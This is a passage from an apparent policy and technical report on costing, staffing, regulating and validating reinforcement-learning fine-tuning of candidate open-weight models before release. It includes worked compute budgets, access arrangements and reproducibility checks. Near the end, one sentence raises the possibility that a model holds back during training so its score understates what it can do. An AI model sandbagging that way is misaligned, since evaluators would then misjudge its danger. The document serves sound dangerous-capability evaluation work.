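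### Trainer, generation servers and containers

Training uses three groups of machines. Generation servers run the current model and produce its actions. Containers, usually running on ordinary processors, carry out those actions and return the output. The trainer collects the finished rollouts, updates the weights and sends the new weights to the generation servers.

In the simplest arrangement, the trainer waits until every rollout in the batch has finished, and the servers then wait for the trainer. One slow test suite can hold up hundreds of processors, and Hugging Face suggests that they can sit idle 60% of the time. Most programs in its survey therefore generate and train at the same time on separate processors. *MOLT* (2026), which introduces a newer training program, reports that this made training 2.4 times faster. The drawback is the stale samples described above.

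The trainer also needs an exact record of each rollout, partly because of the numerical mismatches Prime Intellect ran into. *MintAct* (2026), on an agent that works from screen images, reconstructs rollouts from the token IDs saved during generation. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), on a model for scientific work, also saves the probability the server gave each token.

The containers can outnumber the other parts of the system. Cursor used graphics processors in three regions and ordinary processors in four. Each of its clusters can start more than 500 machines a second and manage hundreds of thousands at once. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes the system that DeepSeek has used for its agents since V3.2. DSec can pause containers when a training job has to give up its processors and resume them later. An agent can also prepare a container and save it as a new environment, without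 a separate build step.

Mixture-of-experts models make most of this harder. Each layer contains many blocks of weights, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion for any one token. It therefore needs about as much arithmetic per token as an ordinary 32-billion-parameter model, but the trainer has to keep all the experts in memory.

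Full training of Kimi K2.5 needs about 17 terabytes of memory, assuming an illustrative 16 bytes per parameter for weights, gradients and running averages. That would take more than 200 processors with 80 gigabytes each. On the same assumption, an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters needs seven such processors. Long rollouts need more memory in both cases.

The router also causes trouble, because a tiny numerical difference can make the trainer send a token to different experts than the generation server did, which changes the probability the trainer calculates for that token. Cursor's servers record which experts they used, and the trainer uses the same ones unless its own router rates them as implausible. The program also has to spread the experts over many processors and gather them again to send out new weights. Cursor reduces the traffic by sending only the changes since the last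 step, which total a few gigabytes for the whole model.

Free software handles much of this. The table shows the state of several programs in March 2026, according to Hugging Face.

| Program | Developer | Adapters in reinforcement learning | Spreads experts across processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| verl | ByteDance | Yes | Yes |
| prime-rl | Prime Intellect | Yes | Yes |
| Miles | RadixArk | Yes | Yes |
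| NeMo-RL | Nvidia | In part | Yes |
| slime | THUDM | No | Yes |
| PipelineRL | ServiceNow | Yes | No |
| open-instruct | Ai2 | No | No |

Researchers still build on verl, as in MintAct and *SAIL* (2026), which describes training agents for scientific tasks. MOLT runs the same code on models from 4 billion to 753 billion parameters and reaches 92% of the speed of a program built on Nvidia's more complex Megatron software. Occamy's developers have published their own training code as Dressage.

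### A worked example

Suppose the candidate uses 32 billion parameters per token, and the evaluator trains it for 500 steps. Each step has 128 tasks with 16 rollouts each, and the model writes 50,000 tokens in each rollout.

Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Training on that token takes about six, two to repeat the calculation and four to work out how each weight should change.

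| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 500 × 128 × 16 | 1.02 million |
| Generated tokens | 1.02 million × 50,000 | 51 billion |
| Operations to generate | 2 × 32 billion × 51 billion | 3.3 × 10²¹ |
| Operations to train | 6 × 32 billion × 51 billion | 9.8 × 10²¹ |
| GPU-hours to generate | at 5 × 10¹³ operations per second | 18,200 |
| GPU-hours to train | at 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second | 9,100 |
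| Container-hours | ten minutes per rollout | 170,000 |

The total is about 27,000 GPU-hours. Training takes three times as many operations as generation but half the time, because the trainer can process a finished rollout all at once. A generation server has to produce each rollout one token at a time and spends much of its time moving weights in and out of memory.

The assumed generation speed is about 780 tokens per second on each processor. Hugging Face gives about 1,200 for a 32-billion-parameter model on one H100, so the assumption is cautious by comparison. At that higher speed, the total would fall to about 21,000 hours, but agents build up long histories, which take up memory and slow the servers down.

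EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October, completed rentals averaged $2.74 per GPU-hour on one index, while the median advertised price was $3.53. The run would cost about $75,000 at the lower price and $96,000 at the higher one. The containers would add about $17,000 at an illustrative rate of ten cents an hour.

With 256 processors in constant use, the run would take four and a half days and use an average of 1,600 containers at a time. On a single machine with eight processors, it would take almost five months. A small team could therefore afford the run but would have to rent a cluster to finish it in time.

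Adapters would remove about a third of the trainer's 9,100 hours, which is only 11% of the total. Their main advantage is that they let the evaluator use fewer processors at a time.

The length of the rollouts and the number of runs change the bill much more. At $2.74 per GPU-hour and without containers, it comes to:

| Tokens per rollout | GPU-hours per run | One run | Three runs | Ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
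| 10,000 | 5,500 | $15,000 | $45,000 | $150,000 |
| 50,000 | 27,300 | $75,000 | $224,000 | $748,000 |
| 200,000 | 109,200 | $299,000 | $898,000 | $3.0 million |

The figures for 200,000 tokens are probably too low because the calculation leaves out the compute needed to relate each new token to all the earlier ones. That compute grows faster than the length of the rollout.

### What the estimate leaves out

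An agent also reads tool output, which the example did not count. Suppose each rollout has 50 turns, and in each turn the model writes 1,000 tokens and receives 1,000 tokens of tool output. The servers then have to read 50,000 extra tokens per rollout, and the trainer has to process 100,000 tokens instead of 50,000. This raises the total from 27,000 GPU-hours to about 39,000.

That assumes the servers keep their intermediate results between turns. If the results are lost, perhaps because other rollouts took the memory while the agent waited for a slow test, the servers have to process the whole history again. If this happened at every turn, they would process almost 2.5 million tokens per rollout. Even if this processing were as efficient as training, it would take about eight times as long as generating the 50,000 tokens. An evaluator should check how often the servers reuse their results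 before starting a long run.

Failed runs are harder to budget for. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes only about 1,000 of its original 48,000 GPU-hours to failures, calibration and pilot runs. But its experiments were hundreds of small, similar runs, so one round of tuning could serve many of them. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, four times as many as their largest run took, but their purpose was to compare methods.

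An evaluator who is training an unfamiliar model and has to get a single large run right should expect to spend several times the price of that run. Some faults appear late. Cursor found that a faster, approximate form of division in one number format made training collapse after about a hundred steps. In the worked example, such a fault would waste $15,000 before anyone noticed.

The tasks could easily cost more than all of this. The example draws 64,000 tasks, and Cursor never trained on the same one twice. Barber and Denain were told that tasks cost $200 to $2,000 each, so 64,000 different ones would cost between $13 million and $128 million. Buying 1,000 tasks and using each one 64 times would reduce that to between $200,000 and $2 million, but the model might start to memorise solutions. Khatri and colleagues also reused their problems, but permanently dropped any that the model solved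 at least 90% of the time.

Checking the tasks adds to the cost. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* reports spending at least $1.30 on language models per audited task, not counting some of the agents used. This is very little compared with the price of a commissioned task.

### What real runs have cost

Most published agent runs are much smaller than the example. *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026) describes training eight-billion-parameter agents in three days on four H200 processors. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), each run on coding tasks with a 32-billion-parameter model took about 16 hours on 256 H100s. *SERA* cites a similar figure for SkyRL-Agent, another coding project.

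The table prices every run at $2.74 per GPU-hour, which makes the runs easier to compare but understates the cost of newer processors such as the GB200.

| Run | Model | GPU-hours | Cost at $2.74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* | 8 billion parameters, agent | 288 (H200) | $800 |
| *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* | 9 billion, coding agent | 168–401 (MI355X) | $500–$1,100 |
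| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | 32 billion, coding agent | 4,096 (H100) | $11,000 |
| SkyRL-Agent, cited in *SERA* | 32 billion, coding agent | 4,601 (H100) | $13,000 |
| Worked example | 32 billion active, agent | 27,300 | $75,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, cited by Khatri and colleagues | Reasoning without tools | 100,000 (H800) | $274,000 |
| Largest run by Khatri and colleagues | 8 billion, reasoning without tools | 100,000 (GB200) | $274,000 |

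The example costs about six times as much as the two published runs with 32-billion-parameter coding agents. It is therefore a more determined effort than most academic work, but a small one for a developer. It would add only 1.3% to the 2.1 million hours of OpenAI's main training run for gpt-oss-120b. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1-Zero used a larger share, 3.75% as much computing as the original training.

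R1-Zero also provides a rough check on the arithmetic. Its training used 5.3 million rollouts, according to Thinking Machines, or about 68 GPU-seconds per rollout. The example uses 96 GPU-seconds per rollout, which is plausible for an agent that writes 50,000 tokens.

Each INTELLECT-3 step took 25 minutes on 512 GPUs, or about 213 GPU-hours, almost four times the 55 that the example allows. Batch sizes and rollout lengths differ between projects, so the example isn't necessarily wrong by that factor. But real systems have idle processors, slow containers and repeated reading, which the simple formula ignores. An evaluator can time ten full-sized steps before committing to a budget.

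## Getting the weights, the machines and the time

Many organisations could pay $75,000 for a training run, but only the developer has the weights before release. Anyone else who wants to run the test therefore needs the developer's permission, and the developer usually decides how long they get.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, a tester can send the model prompts and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internal workings and lets the tester fine-tune the model on data they choose. White-box access exposes the internals fully and lets the tester choose the loss function, the formula that determines how training changes the weights.

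The choice of loss function matters a great deal for agents. A tester who can only supply data can still have the model attempt tasks, keep the successes and fine-tune on them, but reinforcement learning also needs a loss that weights each attempt by its advantage. In Golubev and colleagues' experiment, one round of training on successes produced only about a third of the total gain.

Charnock and colleagues say that fine-tuning access is especially valuable for models that people can modify after release. The main objection to deep access is that a tester might steal the weights or work out how the developer built the model. This risk is serious for a closed model but much less so for one whose weights the developer plans to publish within weeks. The developer must still protect its training methods, and also the weights if it cancels the release because of the test results.

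### Who does the training

The test can be staffed in five main ways.

| Arrangement | What the tester can see and change | Who pays for computing | Where the candidate's weights are | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer trains and reports | Everything, including private training software | Developer | With the developer | Developer |
| Developer trains, outsiders review the method | Whatever records the developer shares; reviewers can propose changes | Developer | With the developer | Both, under a contract |
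| Tester trains through a hosted service | Data, loss function and training loop, but not the weights | Tester or a sponsor | On the host's servers | Tester, within the terms of access |
| Tester trains on the developer's machines | Possibly the weights and training software, under supervision | Developer | With the developer | Both, under a contract |
| Government institute trains on its own machines | The weights, but not necessarily the developer's software | Government | A copy leaves the developer | Government, within confidentiality terms |

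A developer that does all the testing itself has the best access to the model but the least reason to look hard for bad news. OpenAI and Thinking Machines, for example, ran their own fine-tuning studies. Government institutes also test some models, so the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) goes too far in saying that safety claims still rest entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors they choose.

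Outside review, as METR did for OpenAI, requires little from the reviewer beyond staff time. Its value depends on which records the reviewer can see. Charnock and colleagues describe a range from a yes-or-no assurance about internal results to full reports and transcripts. In one evaluation, OpenAI gave METR only an assurance that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own. A reviewer of a training run needs much more, including the reward curve, a sample of rollouts and the success rate on each task before training. Without these, the reviewer can't tell whether a model improved little because of its own limits or because the training run was poor.

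A tester who works on the developer's machines can check these things directly, and may be able to use the developer's training software, which is probably better than the tester's own. Charnock and colleagues mention ways that other industries limit the risk, such as accounts that expire automatically, access only to what each person needs, logs of every action, and escorts for visitors. All of this takes up the developer's staff time, so they suggest appointing one person to coordinate the evaluation.

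Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of hardware, could in principle let a tester work on a model without being able to copy it. But existing versions need all parties to be online at once and are still inefficient for computations as large as a training run, so supervised access looks more practical for now.

### How hosted training works

According to Thinking Machines, hosted training services like its own Tinker let users fine-tune a model with their own data, loss functions and training loops while the provider keeps the weights.

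When training an agent, the tester can keep the tasks, containers and verifier on their own machines. Their program sends a task to the host, whose servers run the model and return its next action. The program runs that action in a container and sends back the output, repeating this exchange until the rollout ends. The verifier then scores the attempts. The program calculates their advantages from the scores and sends the host the data and loss function for an update. The host calculates the gradients, updates the weights and uses the new version for the next batch. The tester sees everything the model writes but never holds the weights file, so they can't copy it.

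This spares the tester the hardest engineering, although they still have to provide the containers, which would cost about $17,000 in the worked example.

The tester also has to trust settings they can't inspect, such as numerical precision, which affected the results in one of Khatri and colleagues' comparisons. If the host chose badly, the tester would probably attribute the poor results to the model. As a precaution, the tester can first train a public model on the service and compare the result with that of a run on rented processors.

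Thinking Machines considers hosted training safer than release because the provider can monitor use, maintain guardrails and revoke access. These controls can also obstruct a test. A tester who trains a model to comply with harmful requests looks much like an attacker, so the host has to approve the work in advance and switch off any guardrails that would interfere. The host may also see the tester's tasks, which is a problem if the host is the developer and the tasks are supposed to stay secret.

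Thinking Machines proposes hosted fine-tuning as a stage between selling access to a model's output and publishing its weights. Vetted researchers and defenders could train the model while the developer can still withdraw it. Several independent teams would probably find more than a single team would. The company stresses that a model doesn't have to move to the next stage, and it hasn't yet said what evidence would justify each step.

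### What outside testers can afford

Thinking Machines offers Tinker grants of up to $50,000 in credits for safety research. OpenAI imagined an adversary with a seven-figure budget, which is 20 to almost 200 times the largest grant.

At the rental price of $2.74 per GPU-hour, $50,000 buys about 18,200 hours, or two-thirds of the hours needed for the single run in the worked example. It would pay for three runs if the rollouts were only 10,000 tokens long. These comparisons are rough because Tinker has its own prices, but a grant of this size clearly suits short tasks or a small pilot better than a full test of a large agent.

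Thinking Machines wants some grantees to estimate how much safeguards degrade as an attacker spends more time, data or effort. It also asks whether a model can learn planning, tool use and subject knowledge separately, then combine them in harmful ways that nobody demonstrated. The grants fund research on open-weight models but do not promise early access to unreleased ones. They can improve the testing method, but they don't give anyone a say in a particular release.

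Public computing programmes could support similar preparation. Kelley (2026) reports in *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* that the US National Science Foundation announced a centre in September 2026 to help expand researchers' access to computing power and other resources. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the state's 2025 AI law, SB 53, sets up a consortium to design a framework for CalCompute, a public cloud platform for AI research. Evaluators could use such machines to rehearse on public models. The developer of a candidate model would want to know much more about their security before letting anyone copy unreleased weights to them.

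The US government already funds research centres with secure facilities. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposes using several of them, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors of frontier models. These centres don't depend on AI developers for money and have staff with experience in both AI and cybersecurity. Liu is writing about the government's capability benchmarks, but the centres' facilities would also suit a test that trains a model to attack computers.

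### What government institutes can do

An institute with its own copy of the weights could train the candidate without the developer's help. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) argues that state-backed testers can also draw on national security expertise that others lack. But such an institute would need a large cluster, since full training of a model the size of Kimi K2.5 takes more than 200 processors by the previous section's arithmetic.

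UK AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model from Anthropic, according to Charnock and colleagues. In its first year, UK AISI concentrated on models likely to match or beat the best available, a priority that would leave out many open-weight candidates. Thinking Machines credits UK AISI, Anthropic and the research group EleutherAI with work on filtering dangerous material out of training data. Testing such filters involves training models, so the institute has relevant research experience, although training another developer's candidate before release is different.

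The US counterpart, formerly called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has voluntary agreements with major developers to evaluate models before release, chiefly for cyber, biological and chemical risks, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave the centre's parent agency access to major new models before and after release. Those agreements did not cover some frontier companies or provide for publishing the results.

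The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes it as "tiny" and reports that it has no permanent leader and no longer publishes its research. Outsiders therefore have little chance of learning whether its tests include training. Its independence is also in doubt. The White House asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), and the administration planned to move three senior officials there, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

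In June 2026 President Trump ordered several agencies to design a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to AI models. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) lets developers provide access to a "covered frontier model" under confidentiality terms. The National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, using a classified benchmark of cyber capability. Liu objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges who meets it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes.

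The order does not mention weights or fine-tuning, so a developer could give the government access without letting it train anything. The agencies may have settled this in the detailed framework, which the White House finalised in August but had not published by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

For open weights, the benchmark could have the same weakness as DeepSeek's tiers if the NSA measures only the version a developer submits. An outsider could train the model past the threshold after release, when the government could do little about it. The Congressional Research Service reports that the administration has required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, but nobody can suspend access to weights people have already downloaded.

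### What the rules ask of developers

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) comes closest to requiring this kind of test. The code is voluntary and is meant to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act, according to CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University. Its safety chapter covers only models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Developers who sign the code promise a full risk assessment before they put such a model on the market.

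The European Commission's appendix on evaluations lists fine-tuning as an example of the state-of-the-art elicitation that signatories must use. They must also at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario". Many of those actors could train an open-weight model, so it is hard to see how its developer could match them without training it too. But the developer writes the scenarios, and one who considers only hobbyists could meet this clause on a hobbyist's budget, though the state-of-the-art requirement would still apply.

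Signatories must also bring in qualified independent evaluators and give them adequate access, information, time and computing. In principle, this makes the developer pay for an outside test. The computing should be enough for long runs and repeats, but the Code sets no amount, and a developer might well argue that a $75,000 training run goes beyond what is adequate.

The developer is not allowed to store or analyse the evaluators' inputs and outputs without their permission. This protects held-out tasks but conflicts with the monitoring that makes hosted training safe. The two sides could agree, for example, that the developer will log how much compute the evaluators use but not read the rollouts.

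A developer can do without outside evaluators if it searches early and finds none who are qualified, or if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed or on the market before the Code. For the second exemption, the new model must score no higher than the earlier one on light-weight benchmarks, and the developer must know of no other reason to expect materially more risk. The Code does not expressly require the developer to train both models before comparing them, so here too a candidate could pass because it looks weak before training.

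The EU's AI Office oversees this mainly through documents. It receives developers' risk reports and can ask for detailed accounts of their evaluations. It may also offer smaller companies support or resources for outside evaluation. The Code suggests that developers can show a result is reproducible by securely giving the office their evaluation data, code and elicitation methods. If the office also had the weights and enough processors, it could repeat a training run.

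SB 53 requires less. Large developers must publish a safety framework, according to the California Legislature's digest of the law. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) puts it. A company could apparently comply by reporting that it involved none. The disclosures at release apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to another law firm, ZwillGen.

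An earlier version of the bill would have required annual outside audits, but only from 2030, to give the new auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The audits would have checked whether developers followed their own safety protocols, so they would have included a training test only if the developer had promised one in its protocol.

Participation under the federal order is voluntary, and the order cannot be used to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It also relies on existing budgets, which leaves funding for some of the work unclear, as the Congressional Research Service points out. A bill in Congress, H.R. 6356, would require evaluation before deployment for some models. For now, much still depends on the developer. Özcan and colleagues observed in 2025 that one company could freely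 publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release, and the rules since then have only partly changed that.

### How long a tester gets

The Code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of a suitable period for most evaluations. The US order allows the government up to 30 calendar days before the developer's planned release to other trusted partners. The two periods are about the same length, but the European one is a minimum and the American one is a maximum. An earlier outline of the order allowed 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

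Charnock and colleagues find that testers with less than about three weeks usually can't design new methods, adapt their scaffolds or repeat failed tests. Training makes this worse because the main run can't start until the settings work. Suppose the tester has built the environments in advance but needs two weeks of the window for setup, pilot runs and final measurements. The table shows how many GPUs would have to run continuously in the remaining time to finish the worked example's 27,300 GPU-hours.

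| Window | Days left for the main run | Processors needed |
|---|---|---|
| One week | None | Not feasible |
| 14 business days, OpenAI's limit for METR's proposals | 4 | 284 |
| 20 business days | 12 | 95 |
| 30 days | 16 | 71 |
| 90 days | 76 | 15 |

With 90 days, a tester could manage with two ordinary eight-processor machines. The cut to 30 days means renting almost five times as many processors. It also leaves no time to repeat a failed run, unless the tester can get several hundred processors.

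Preparation can make a short testing window much more useful. A developer could share the model's architecture and tool format a month early so that the tester can rehearse on a similar public model. It could also provide an early version of the candidate for pilot runs and save the window for the final weights. The developer gives up little by doing this if it intends to publish the architecture and weights anyway.

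### When the candidate changes after the test

Developers often keep training until shortly before release. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model can change so much within 20 business days that the tested version is a poor guide to the released one. OpenAI's study started from a checkpoint saved before gpt-oss-120b was finished.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written to show how a developer might follow the European and Californian rules, sets points for retesting a model. The imagined developer runs light tests after each post-training phase and whenever effective compute doubles. It repeats the full assessment when the model's capabilities change materially. Under the EU guidelines that METR quotes, a model that its original provider develops further still counts as the same model, so the duty to assess it continues.

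Repeating the entire training test for every small change would be wasteful. Suppose the developer adds a week of training on software tasks after the evaluator has finished. The evaluator can first measure the new version on the held-out tasks without further training. If the score has risen, the new version might also score higher after the evaluator's training, or it might just have learned early what it would have learned during that training.

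A short run can help distinguish these cases. Repeating the first 50 of the worked example's 500 steps would cost about $7,500. If the new version starts higher but its curve soon flattens towards the old result, the earlier test is probably still a fair guide. If it stays well ahead, the evaluator should repeat the full run. Fifty steps can mislead, as Khatri and colleagues found with methods that looked good early, so a close result calls for a longer run.

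The evaluator could also add the weight changes from the first run to the new version and test the combination, which would take little extra work. A high score would show that the danger remains, but a low score would show almost nothing, because changes made for one set of weights may not work on another.

A better solution is to agree in advance on a date after which the developer will not change the model. The evaluator can then publish a cryptographic hash of the tested weights, a short code that changes if any number in the file does. After release, anyone can compare this hash with the hash of the file they download. An evaluator who uses a hosted service has to rely on the host to calculate the hash.

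### Keeping or destroying the trained weights

The evaluator ends up with a version of the model that may be more dangerous than the candidate, and that version still needs protecting if the developer releases the candidate. The adapter that holds the changes made in training can be very small. At two bytes per parameter, the rank-1 adapter in Thinking Machines' experiments would take up about 6 megabytes. Someone who stole such an adapter could combine it with the public weights and have the evaluator's model almost at once.

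The European Commission asks signatories of its Code of Practice to keep a register of every device and location that stores unreleased weights, encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, and decrypt them only into temporary memory. Under the Code, a fine-tuned model is a version of the original model, so these measures should also cover a copy that an evaluator has trained. The Code's security appendix sets no date for deleting such a copy.

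There are good reasons to keep the trained weights for a while, since another team may question the result or a better scaffold may show that the model could do more. But the longer they are stored, the more time somebody has to steal them. Deleting them does not remove the danger completely, because a thief who got the training tasks and settings could repeat the run for the price of the computing.

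Whoever owns the machines will normally hold the trained weights, so if an outside tester uses the developer's machines, a developer that dislikes the result could delete the only copy. The contract should name a custodian before training begins, set a minimum period for keeping the weights, and require both sides to approve any earlier deletion. An institute that trains on its own machines avoids this risk but has to secure the weights itself. The Congressional Research Service warns that sensitive model details gathered in federal systems could attract attackers. A collection of models trained for harm would be an even more attractive target.

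## Checking the result and repeating it

A low score after training may mean that the candidate had little left to learn, or that the evaluator trained it badly. Only the first is a reason to release the weights. The evaluator therefore has to show that the training worked and that repeating it would produce a similar score.

### Signs of a sound run

The average reward during training is a poor guide on its own. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning on a coding agent with eight billion parameters. The reward rose only from 0.47 to 0.51, then collapsed to 0.14 as the model began to reason at length instead of using its tools, and about 80% of its attempts ran out of time. The team kept a checkpoint from before the collapse, which succeeded in 33% of its attempts at 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, up from 19% before training. The small rise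 in reward would have led someone to expect almost no gain. Testing only the final weights would probably have made it look as if training had ruined the model.

In a second run with different tasks, the reward climbed smoothly from 0.54 to 0.73, but success on a finance benchmark rose only from 17% to 22%. Evaluators should therefore choose a checkpoint by its score on the validation tasks, not by its reward.

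Leaving out unfinished attempts can also distort the comparison. Among the attempts that finished, the average reward of Raoof and colleagues' agent fell from 0.65 to 0.54 after training, because it now completed many hard tasks that it used to run out of time on. Counting every timeout as a failure, before and after training, avoids this problem.

Transcripts of failed attempts help explain a disappointing score. If most failures still come from badly formed commands or waiting on slow ones, more training or a better scaffold would probably help, and outsiders will have time to try both. If the agent works sensibly but lacks an idea or a fact, the score is probably closer to the model's real limit. Raoof and colleagues also had a language model compare 30 pairs of transcripts from before and after training, and it rated the trained agent's work higher in 25 of them. The trained agent made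 more tool calls and corrected itself almost twice as often. Of the 100 shared tasks, 18 went from failure to success after training and one went from success to failure.

The evaluator should report more than the single-attempt score. Suppose the agent tries a task *m* times and succeeds *c* times. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, use these counts to estimate the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds (pass@k) and the chance that all of them do (pass^k):

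pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *m*. With three successes in ten attempts, pass@5 is 92% and pass^5 is zero. The evaluator averages each figure over all the tasks. The coding agent DeepSWE solved 34.4% of SWE-bench Verified on average in a single attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times.

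If training raises the single-attempt score but leaves pass@k unchanged, the model has mostly become more reliable at tasks it could already solve occasionally. An attacker who can retry freely gains little from that added reliability. If both scores rise, as the *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes, the model has probably also learned to solve some new tasks.

The untrained baseline needs the same scaffold and settings chosen with equal care. DeepSWE is Qwen3-32B trained further with reinforcement learning. Bjarnason and colleagues ran both models in the scaffold used for that training, at the temperatures their developers recommend. (Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token.) DeepSWE scored 34.4% and Qwen3-32B 23.9%, but at temperature 0, DeepSWE scored 19.2% and Qwen3-32B 22.3%. An evaluator who had tested only at temperature 0 would have concluded that the training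 did harm. Another model, Devstral 2, scored 63.5% in one scaffold and 34.9% in another. It is safest to choose the settings for each model separately, on the validation tasks.

Comparison models should also get the same tasks, budget and freedom to adjust settings. OpenAI did not give the rivals of gpt-oss equal treatment. Each extra run costs about $75,000 in the worked example. An evaluator who can afford only one should test the strongest existing open-weight model in the domain, because the case for release often depends on that comparison. Even an equal time limit can be unfair. Raoof and colleagues gave their larger models more time because a small model may finish in ten minutes what takes a larger, slower one an hour.

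### A positive control

A positive control is a test on a case where the evaluator already knows the right answer. Here, the evaluator runs the same pipeline on an older open-weight model for which someone else has published a gain, and checks whether the pipeline reproduces that gain.

Qwen3-32B is a good choice for the control because anyone can download both the original and DeepSWE. The evaluator first measures both models to check that the scaffold and scoring work, then trains Qwen3-32B with the software, methods and kinds of task intended for the candidate, and compares the gain with DeepSWE's 10.5 points. According to *SERA*'s comparison, training DeepSWE took roughly 9,600 hours on H100 processors, which would cost about $26,000 at the rental price used earlier.

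The first step can fail by itself. The developers of another coding agent, OpenSWE, reported 62.4% on SWE-bench Verified. Raoof and colleagues downloaded the published weights, matched the main settings, and used a scaffold configuration the developers sent them, but measured 44.0% on 100 of the 500 tasks. They could not fully explain the difference. Chance in selecting the 100 tasks is unlikely to account for an 18-point gap, since the standard error is about five points. If an evaluator cannot reproduce the score of a finished model, a low score for the candidate may have the same unknown cause.

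The gain over Qwen3-32B is a better target than DeepSWE's score. Raoof and colleagues list DeepSWE at 42.2% and Qwen3-32B at 29.1%, taking the better of two scaffolds for each. Their DeepSWE score is almost eight points higher than Bjarnason and colleagues' score, but the gains differ by less than three points, at 13.1 for Raoof and colleagues and 10.5 for Bjarnason and colleagues.

The evaluator should decide in advance how much of the gain is enough and use all 500 tasks, because a sample of 50 could easily miss a ten-point difference. If the pipeline recovers nine points in the control but adds only two to the candidate, the candidate probably had little left to learn. If it recovers only two points in the control, a small gain on the candidate is weak evidence of that.

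A successful control does not guarantee that the candidate's run was sound. Qwen3-32B is not a mixture-of-experts model, so a control run on it cannot reveal faults in routing tokens to experts. Kimi K2.5, which Cursor turned into Composer 2, would be a closer match for a large candidate. But Cursor used private tasks and a large training run, so few evaluators could repeat its gains. The starting point also matters. When Raoof and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to Qwen3-8B without first training it on examples, its score on their SWE-bench tasks fell from 5.3% to 1.0%.

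It is also possible that a model holds back during training, so that its score understates what it can do.

### Repeating the test

The same team can repeat the training, changing only the random seed, the number that starts the software's random choices. This shows how much of the first score was due to luck. It cannot reveal a mistake that the team makes every time, such as using a poor scaffold.

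A second team that follows the written recipe on its own machines also tests whether the recipe is complete. If its result differs, the cause may be a setting that the first team did not record. The two teams can narrow down the cause by exchanging weights and measuring each other's models. If both teams get the same scores for the same weights, the difference comes from the training.

A second team can instead take only the candidate, the budget and the held-out tasks, and design its own training. This comes closest to what outsiders do after release, and it can change the result much more than a rerun does. Raoof and colleagues trained eight agents in the same way on tasks from different sources, and their average scores on three benchmarks ranged from 14.1% to 21.7%. Near-repeats of the best run differed by about two points.

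The best source was, surprisingly, a set of short programming puzzles that involved no work across several files. It had ranked 85th of 95 when the same researchers used it to generate examples for a model to imitate. A team that relied on that ranking would probably have left the puzzles out, so asking several teams to choose their own tasks is worth the duplicated effort.

Averaging reruns of one method shows how well that method usually works. Across different designs, the highest valid score matters more, because the evaluator wants to know what a capable outsider could achieve. But choosing the highest score also favors lucky measurements. If four runs have a standard deviation of four points, the best will score about four points above the average. Some of that gap may be a real difference between the models, which an outsider could also get by training four times and keeping the best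 one. The evaluator can separate real improvement from luck by choosing the best model on the validation tasks and then measuring it on the held-out tasks.

### Why two runs differ

The random seed can affect an adapter's starting values, the order of the tasks and the tokens the model samples, but reruns can also differ for other reasons. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, Sahu and Pandey (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter agent to correct particular mistakes on copies of websites, such as failing to click a filter on a job site. When they trained the model twice on the job-site task with identical settings, one version made the right click in 5% of test situations and the other in 86%.

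An earlier draft of their study claimed that training could not teach the model this click, after the model failed in all 14 tests. Five new runs averaged 53%, so they withdrew the claim. An evaluator who made the same mistake before a release would report that the model could not learn a skill, when an outsider could teach it that skill by training it again.

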